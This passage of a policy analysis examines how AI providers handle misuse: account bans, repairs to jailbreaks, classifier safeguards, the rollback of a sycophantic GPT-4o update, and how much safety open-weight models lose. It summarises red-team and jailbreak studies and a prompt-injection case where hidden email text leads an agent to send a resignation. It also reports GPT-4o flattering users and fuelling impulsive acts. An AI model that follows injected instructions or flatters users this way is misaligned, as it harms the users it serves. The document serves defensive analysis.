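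Resellers cause a different problem, because they put many people behind one account. Anthropic found a reseller account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Banning such an account stops all of its customers at once, but the provider may not know who they were and so can't recognise them when they buy access elsewhere. The account's history is also much harder to interpret because it mixes requests from different customers.

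Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to another model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Resellers' demand for working accounts therefore gives criminals a reason to steal more.

Vetted access has held up better in at least one case. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI company's test system and then attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. It made more than a dozen different attempts to get a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. A provider has far fewer points of access to protect when it approves each user than when anyone with an email address and a payment card can sign up.

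### Whether bans do more than delay

These cases suggest that bans have limited effect. A well-funded operator loses a few days, buys new accounts and carries on. A ban also doesn't remove what the user has already made. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but the group had already test-fired a rocket (apparently without success) and built a simulation toolkit that runs offline. The Malian surveillance platform also stayed in use after Anthropic banned its builder, because the platform ran on local models.

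Some operations don't depend much on the provider. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The same case is also good evidence for a more favourable view. The status reports described a programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. Its tactics included forging documents and impersonating American officials. OpenAI's investigators then found online activity that matched some of these descriptions. The Russians behind the Latin American operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Banning them probably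 did little to reduce the propaganda, but what they had written helped OpenAI expose a supposed research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

But this intelligence comes from detection and investigation, and a ban cuts off its source. A provider that leaves an account open may learn who else is involved, but the misuse continues. Leaving the account open is easier to justify when the user is drafting office reports than when they are in the middle of a break-in. A provider can also learn more if it recognises banned users when they return. Anthropic discovered that the chikungunya research had moved beyond a funding proposal only because it found the platform again.

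Bans also hinder operators, although it is hard to measure how much. A returning operator needs a new identity, a new means of payment and a way to hide the connection to the old account. Exposure may also change how an operation behaves. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI had published reports on it. When OpenAI reviewed the operation in 2025, its main African account on X had 172 followers. But the operation had never had much of an audience, so the bans can't fully explain the small following.

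How much a ban disrupts an attacker depends on what the model was doing. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the hackers it banned any new offensive abilities. Those users mostly gained speed and better language, so a short interruption would not have set them back much. Claude was carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report a year later. An attacker who depends on a model that much may have to stop when access ends, unless they have another account or stolen key ready.

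Bans are therefore likely to work best against people with few resources and no spare accounts. They are also less likely to appear in a threat report as repeat offenders, so the published cases probably make bans look less effective than they are overall. For organised groups, the evidence favours the pessimistic view of bans, though investigators can still warn victims and expose the operation.

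### How to tell whether enforcement works

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of successful enforcement. A person banned 29 times adds 29 to the total, and a company with thousands of fake accounts can add thousands. If bans kept people out more effectively, the total might well fall.

Two better measures are the time from an operator's first misuse to the closure of the account, and the time until that operator is working again. Together they give the share of time for which a persistent operator has access:

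share of time with access = d ÷ (d + r)

Here d is the number of days before closure and r is the number of days before a return. In an invented example, a provider takes 21 days to close an account and the operator takes three days to replace it, so the operator has access 87.5 percent of the time. If the provider closes each account after one day, the share falls to 25 percent. But an operator with a second account already open has an r of zero and never loses access, however quickly the provider closes the first. It is therefore very important to find linked accounts and close them together.

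How quickly a provider must act depends on the type of misuse. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so only real-time blocking could have helped. An influence operation may need months to build an audience, so a provider that finds it after three weeks can still prevent most of the harm.

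A provider could also publish the share of banned operators who return within, say, 90 days. It can count only the returning operators it recognises, so outside investigators would need to check whether a sample of exposed operations had reappeared on the same service.

Providers publish little about how quickly they close accounts or how often banned users return. Anthropic's transparency page gives totals for bans and appeals, but neither of these figures. In the first half of 2026, the company received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of appeals and 0.4 percent of bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, since some wrongly banned people never appeal. OpenAI's reports describe networks in detail but don't show how long a typical one lasted. When users reported a wave of ChatGPT closures on 8 November 2026, OpenAI gave neither the number of accounts nor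 a specific reason, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

The public durations come from individual cases, such as the three weeks and the month that attackers spent using stolen keys. Because these cases were selected, averaging them wouldn't give a typical response time. A provider's own records contain the dates needed to calculate one, at least for the accounts it has investigated, and it could publish the median for each type of misuse without naming anyone.

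## Patching and rollback after release

Closing an account stops one person, but the jailbreak they used still works for everyone else until the provider fixes the safeguard. Fixing a hosted model changes it for all users at once, whether or not they want the change. People who run a model locally choose which version to use, which matters much more for some faults than for others.

### The repair cycle

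A repair begins when the provider learns of a jailbreak. Some providers run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws, work with red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, and search their own traffic. When Anthropic released the hosted model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It uses these records to study and respond to jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models and planned to keep the search running after release.

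The provider then reproduces the jailbreak and decides how urgent it is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for hacking jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use or is easier to find. Staff can raise the resulting level, for example if nobody can see a quick fix, but they can't lower it.

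Next, engineers generate variants of the jailbreak, because an attacker who finds one version blocked will probably try another. They use the variants to retrain a classifier or write a new rule. Before releasing the change, they test it on harmless requests to see how many it wrongly blocks, and rerun the original jailbreak to check that it now fails. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check the new model for old weaknesses. Once the provider installs the change on its servers, the change applies to every user's next request.

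### Reports that go nowhere

The cycle can't start until a report reaches someone who can act on it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both work on AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks related to hacking pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing such an agreement and can tell other affected companies.

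Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no programme for reporting flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

Hijacking flaws fit more easily into ordinary security programmes. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, researchers used OpenAI's bug bounty to report a way to hijack an AI agent through text hidden in an email.

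Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) began research on such methods in *Rapid Response*. They noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours. They therefore studied how well a provider could repair a safeguard after seeing a jailbreak succeed, instead of trying to build one that nobody could break.

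Researchers tested six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a separate classifier that checked requests. For each strategy, they gave the defence one or more examples of successful jailbreaks. Another language model studied each example and wrote similar jailbreaks for different harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. These variations give the classifier a better chance of learning to recognise the technique, rather than just the topic of the original example.

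Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples:

- retraining the classifier that checks requests;
- showing that classifier the most similar known jailbreaks each time it makes a decision;
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the text;
- writing filters that look for particular patterns of characters;
- adding protective wording to the user's request before the model reads it.

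Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent on average. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy that the defence had not seen, and their success rate fell by 93.6 percent. The pattern filters did well on familiar attacks, but their performance dropped much more than retraining's on the altered ones. All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though retraining did so only slightly.

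The generated variants accounted for much of the benefit. When the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12 percent of attacks still succeeded across the familiar and altered sets. When they used the full number of variants, about 1.3 percent succeeded.

After a 93.6 percent reduction, roughly one in 16 of the altered attacks that used to work still succeeds. If attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries 16 of these attacks has about a 65 percent chance that at least one works. The real chance could be higher, because the researchers prepared the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker can study the repaired system and adapt to it. But each failed attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker's account.

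Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it couldn't stop the answer in time. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because the provider can repair the safeguard before the attacker has finished.

### Changing the prompt, the classifier or the model

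The easiest part of the system for the provider to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, because editing it requires no training. GPT-5.6's system prompt, for instance, contains the rules on when the model must ask permission before acting on a user's computer, partly so that OpenAI can update them quickly. But instructions only influence a model's behaviour, and many jailbreaks work by overriding them. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the protective wording beat the retrained classifier when neither had generated variants to learn from, but it barely improved as the number of variants grew, and the classifier overtook it.

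Retraining a classifier takes longer, because engineers need new examples and have to check that it doesn't block legitimate requests. But they can retrain it without changing the main model, so this is unlikely to make the model worse at writing or arithmetic.

Retraining the main model is the most expensive choice and the hardest to test, since it can change any of the model's behaviour. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI improved the classifiers around the model. For Astra, it then put more work into making the model itself resist jailbreaks. This repair is slower, but it still works if a request gets past the classifiers.

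A provider may retrain sooner when the model has a narrower job. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repair to an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent by hiding instructions in emails and web pages, and to learn from each success and failure. When this attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI retrained the agent to ignore it, sent the new version to all users of the browser, and strengthened the safeguards around the agent.

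A rollback requires no training, because the earlier version already exists and people have used it. However, the provider loses any improvements it has made since then.

### How long repairs take

The fastest repairs that laboratories have disclosed were for hijacked agents. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. The combination could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In June 2026, the security company Zenity reported a flaw that let an attacker direct a hidden agent by email, using connections the victim had already authorised. SecurityWeek dates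 the report to 4 June and the repair to 8 June.

Fixes for jailbreaks are harder to time, because there is often no single faulty component to correct. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI's fixes included changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and further training its classifiers. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. The testers could continue only because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, so the repairs and the bans made each other more effective.

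A later case was less reassuring. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

Repairs may usually be slower than these examples suggest, since a company has more reason to announce a one-day fix than a slow one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that laboratories set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish each model's time to repair and the number and severity of its jailbreaks.

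### The rollback of GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in detail how OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

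The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead. It later concluded that the fault probably came from a combination of several changes, each apparently useful alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

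OpenAI afterwards promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release, but acknowledged that tests won't catch everything and that real use reveals some faults. This approach depends on being able to reverse a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within about five days.

OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. It could remove the official copy, but Casper and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. At more than 3 million downloads a month, a model with a fault that took five days to find and correct would have been downloaded about half a million times in that period, though some of those would be repeat downloads by the same people or by automated systems. OpenAI could publish corrected weights, but each user would have to decide whether to install them.

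### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The interruption of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was only partly a safety withdrawal. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with strict limits on hacking. Despite those limits, researchers at Amazon got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to selected partners.

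Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The program lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, older and less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, is less favourable to the company. It reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and notes that the severity was still in dispute. The government's motive was therefore safety, while Anthropic withdrew the model to comply with an order it thought unjustified. The case is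 good evidence that a host can take a model away from its users within hours, but much weaker evidence that this model was dangerous.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The 19 days offline included discussions with the government and outside testing, so they don't show how long the repair took. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds returned slightly later, so even a hosted model may not change everywhere at once.

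### What hosted repairs miss or break

Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. This figure resembles Peng and colleagues' result for familiar attacks, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles altered ones, which were harder to block in their study. GPT-5.6 had a similar problem before release. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's findings, UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing, and OpenAI fixed the specific ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

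CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from a limited number of examples, so the boundary it learns is always approximate. New examples improve it near known attacks, but attackers can look for different ones, and some now automate the search.

Making a safeguard stricter can block more variants, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 caused more false flags during ordinary programming. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI also added a button for retrying a blocked request on a less capable model.

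Loosening a safeguard can take a lot of work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define harmful biology, consulting experts, producing new training examples and retraining the classifier. They then had to confirm that it still caught dangerous requests. The update cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 percent, so people could again ask about their symptoms or laboratory results. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it could not be used for professional drug research.

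Repairs and withdrawals can also break products that other companies have built on a model. After Fable 5 was suspended, Willison's program received an error message recommending an older model. A business product that requested Fable 5 by name would have received the same error and stopped working unless the business had prepared an alternative. Smaller changes cause less obvious problems. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to have little effect and didn't announce it in advance, so a developer whose chatbot became more flattering might have spent days looking for the cause in their own code.

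### Willing and hostile users

The developer of an open-weight model can repair some faults after release by publishing a new version and asking people to install it. Whether this helps depends on whether the person who controls a given copy wants the repair.

Users of local models have the clearest reason to install a patch when it stops attackers from hijacking their agents. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, an attacker sends a user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

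When someone uses a jailbreak to write malware, the person exploiting the fault also controls the model, so they will keep the unpatched copy. They may not even need the jailbreak, because they can remove the refusals through fine-tuning.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 honest people use a model that hostile web pages can hijack, and the developer has a repair ready on day 3. If the model is hosted, everyone gets the repair that day, and the total exposure is 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 user-days. If the model is local, suppose 80 percent of users install the update between day 3 and day 30, at a steady rate. Those 800 people are exposed for an average of 16.5 days, and the other 200 for the whole month:

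exposure in the first 30 days = (800 × 16.5) + (200 × 30) = 19,200 user-days

This exposure is more than six times that of the hosted users, but 36 percent less than the 30,000 user-days without a repair. From day 30, the update prevents 80 percent of the exposure. But the 200 people who haven't updated may be in more danger than before, because attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw in the old version.

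Suppose the fault is a jailbreak and one more user is an attacker. The attacker can use the jailbreak for three days on the hosted model before having to find another, but can use it indefinitely on the local model, whether 80 percent of the honest users update or all of them do.

Some cases fall between these two. A bank might run an open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. A customer who tries to jailbreak it is hostile, but the bank controls the copy and will want the patch. Flattery is less straightforward than hijacking, because the people who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. OpenAI could roll back the hosted version without asking them, but if they had been running it locally, some would probably have kept it, perhaps including those it was harming most.

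Users who want an update may also find it difficult to install. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected ones and test the result, or wait for whoever supplied its version to do so.

An attacker's old copy of a model may become less dangerous over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then would have scored high on the company's severity scale, but the same ability would score zero today because every security scanner now detects the flaw. The danger falls only where defenders can fix what the model finds, so instructions for making a poison would remain just as useful to someone who kept the old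 weights.

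## How much the safety of closed models depends on these levers

If a hosted model kept its refusal training but lost its provider's other protections, anyone could send it unlimited requests, with no classifier checking the answers and nobody closing accounts or repairing safeguards. The best evidence on how well it would resist attacks comes from tests that run the same attacks on a model with and without its classifiers.

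### The same attacks with and without classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests for *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permitted explaining school chemistry, for example, and forbade purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers had these translated, reworded and disguised to add variety. They then trained separate request and answer classifiers on these examples. Anthropic later replaced the two classifiers with a single one.

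The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version. About 183 people actively took part and, by the researchers' estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission answered all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version was far too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's own website.

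Sharma and colleagues then tested a sample of the participants' attacks against the model with different sets of protections. With no protection, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded. Refusal training reduced this only to 14 percent. Adding the request classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent. The starting figure was low, probably because many participants had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model gave them little useful information.

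A second test used less strict classifiers and jailbreaks that the researchers had confirmed could work on a model without refusal training. The jailbreak success rate was 86 percent with refusal training alone and fell below 5 percent with the classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to generate answers by 23.7 percent.

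Both tests make refusal training look weaker than it is in everyday use, because they consist entirely of attempts to get around it, and dangerous questions asked outright are easier to refuse. Refusal training has also improved since then, at least at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra resisted far more hacking jailbreaks than its predecessor. Today's best models may therefore be harder to jailbreak than those of early 2025.

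Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues. In 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, and none that got all eight answered in the required detail. The older design failed 13 times in 695,000 attempts. This difference doesn't prove an improvement, because if the new system were no better than the old and attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing at most one failure. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

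The reduction in computation is much clearer. The new classifiers need about 3.5 percent as much as the previous generation, so expense is no longer a good reason for a host to go without them.

Classifiers can also make successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions when it had to work through the disguises used in two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. A person who has removed the refusals from a local model can ask in plain language and avoids this loss of accuracy.

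### One model, released twice

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, come close to the thought experiment because they are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and gave Mythos 5, without the hacking classifiers, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

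When a classifier detects a request in one of these fields, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. To test the classifiers, Anthropic turned off this fallback and gave Fable 5 a series of hacking tasks. Fable 5 made no progress on them, but the test did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic says that without the classifiers, the same model had the strongest hacking abilities of any model in the world. In the system card for the pair, Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

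A model keeps its refusal training when the classifiers are lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But it answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than they did, and it was more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Unlike a host, a model on its own can't check whether a customer really is a security tester.

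Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is good evidence that the company doesn't think refusal training is enough on its own. It chose not to sell the model without classifiers, even though it had a strong commercial reason to leave out a safeguard that annoys paying customers.

An automated attack test supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. The attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. These are different models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the classifiers. Most of the tasks were also simple.

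### What companies rely on when they release a model

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections each one requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

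Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had passed the first threshold but not the second. To justify releasing it, the company therefore argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with new weapons, and relies on safeguards for known weapons, where it can't make that argument. Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Opus 5 and gave it the protections it already used for Opus 4.8.

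Safeguards against hacking also depend on how well a model can hack. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of its older Opus models. For Fable 5, the company sorted hacking-related requests into four groups. According to SecurityBrief UK, the classifiers block the "prohibited" group, which includes ransomware, and the "high-risk dual use" group, which includes the penetration testing that security firms do professionally.

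Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the argument for releasing it depends on slowing attackers down. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This approach requires the provider to host the model, because the classifiers that slow attackers down run on the provider's computers, and the delay helps only if the provider is monitoring use and can act on what it sees.

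OpenAI's safeguards for Astra work in much the same way, and Google combines its probes in Gemini with account closures.

| Safeguard | Who relies on it | Does it need a host? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of dangerous ability | Anthropic, for new biological weapons and for hacking by weaker models | No |
| Refusal training | Anthropic, OpenAI | No, but anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Classifiers and activation probes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Yes, because a local user can leave them out |
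| Passing risky questions to a weaker model | Anthropic | Yes |
| Stored records and account reviews | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| Fewer restrictions for vetted users | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| Finding and repairing jailbreaks | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anyone can look for them, but only a host can repair every copy |

If a company published the weights of Fable 5.1, it could not keep the same safety case, because only refusal training would still support the part about known biological weapons.

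### Closed models with weak safeguards

The provider of a closed model has these levers but may not use them well. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four hosted models for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them randomly into 1,000 attacks and with expert guidance into another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and hacking.

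Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 guided attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for the other two models at more than $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists.

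Developers can close these gaps, but not necessarily all at once. The previous Grok had ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the guided test, and Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as the previous version or more.

A good result in this test is a minimum standard, as FAR.AI stresses. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's answers. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI's testers had found one in only six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the same UK AISI team using a custom program to send thousands of questions to another AI system, until the system gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

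By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, but the effort they required varied. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one and more than seven hours for the other. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation).

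The type of harm also mattered. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's attack team, says that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also says open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. However, the institute's report notes that poorly defended closed models took about as little time to break as open-weight ones. Publishing the weights of those models would remove much less protection than publishing Fable 5's would.

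A seven-hour delay protects a hosted model more than a locally run one, because the provider can close the attacker's account during those hours and repair the safeguard afterwards. Without those measures, the delay may offer little protection, since a determined group can easily spend a day on an attack.

Counting jailbreaks also requires agreement on what one is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker said he had broken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to answer requests blocked only as a precaution, from those that enable real harm. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic has an interest in calling a jailbreak minor. FAR.AI's fixed threshold of 75 percent has the advantage that outsiders set it before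 the tests.

### Reading "no malicious activity found"

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious hacking on any Fable or Mythos model. The only case in the report that involved these models concerned distillation. Hackers in the report had made heavy use of the company's weaker models.

Safeguards could well explain this, because an attacker who tries Fable 5 and gets answers from Opus 4.8 gains nothing by paying more for Fable 5. Restricted access could explain the result for Mythos, which only approved organisations could use. In both explanations, the protection comes from the levers and has little to do with refusal training.

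But Fable 5 had little time to attract misuse. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, or about 274 days. The public could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of those days because of its June launch and suspension. Investigations also take time, so an operation that began in August might not have been discovered before the report was published.

The fallback also makes "no malicious activity on Fable" harder to interpret. If a hacker chose Fable 5 and the classifiers caught the request, Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. Depending on how Anthropic counts such exchanges, its records could list that hacker as an Opus user. The finding would then be partly a result of how the system routes requests.

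Nor can the statement show that no misuse occurred. If a provider has the same chance c of detecting each of n separate operations, then

chance of finding none = (1 − c)ⁿ

Suppose there were five operations. A provider that detects half of them on average would miss all five about 3 percent of the time, so finding none would be fairly strong evidence that there weren't five. A provider that detects only 20 percent would miss all five about 33 percent of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence. Anthropic hasn't published its detection rate, and the attackers able to get past Fable 5's classifiers are probably also the hardest to detect.

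The distillation case shows that people with bad intentions did get access to at least one of these models. The most plausible reading is that the safeguards made Fable 5 unattractive for hacking during its first months, but a short record on one company's service is not enough to establish how rare misuse was.

### Which harms depend on the levers

The safety of closed models depends on these levers most for hacking. The strongest models can hack, and attackers and defenders send them much the same requests, so preventing misuse depends heavily on vetting users. Even so, providers are relaxing some of these restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 did not.

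For known biological and chemical weapons, the safety of closed models depends mostly on these levers, because models can already help with them and refusal training alone has done poorly against jailbreaks. For new ones, safety still depends partly on the models' lack of ability, if Anthropic's uncertain judgement is right. Classifiers also perform best on biological and chemical weapons, perhaps because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about them, so a provider can be strict without blocking many legitimate requests.

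Fraud and propaganda are different because the individual requests look ordinary. A model that refused to write friendly messages or political articles would be useless, so refusal training and classifiers can't stop much, and models have been capable enough to help with both for years. That leaves investigating and banning accounts, which is slower. Preventing these harms depends almost entirely on the levers, but the levers are weak here, and losing them would do less damage than it would for hacking.

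Refusal training matters most with people who ask for something dangerous on impulse and give up when the model refuses. They have no jailbreak and wouldn't know how to alter a model. This training could also protect against them on a local machine, if the developer has done it and the user hasn't chosen an uncensored copy. Not every developer has done it thoroughly. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

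## What oversight remains once weights are public

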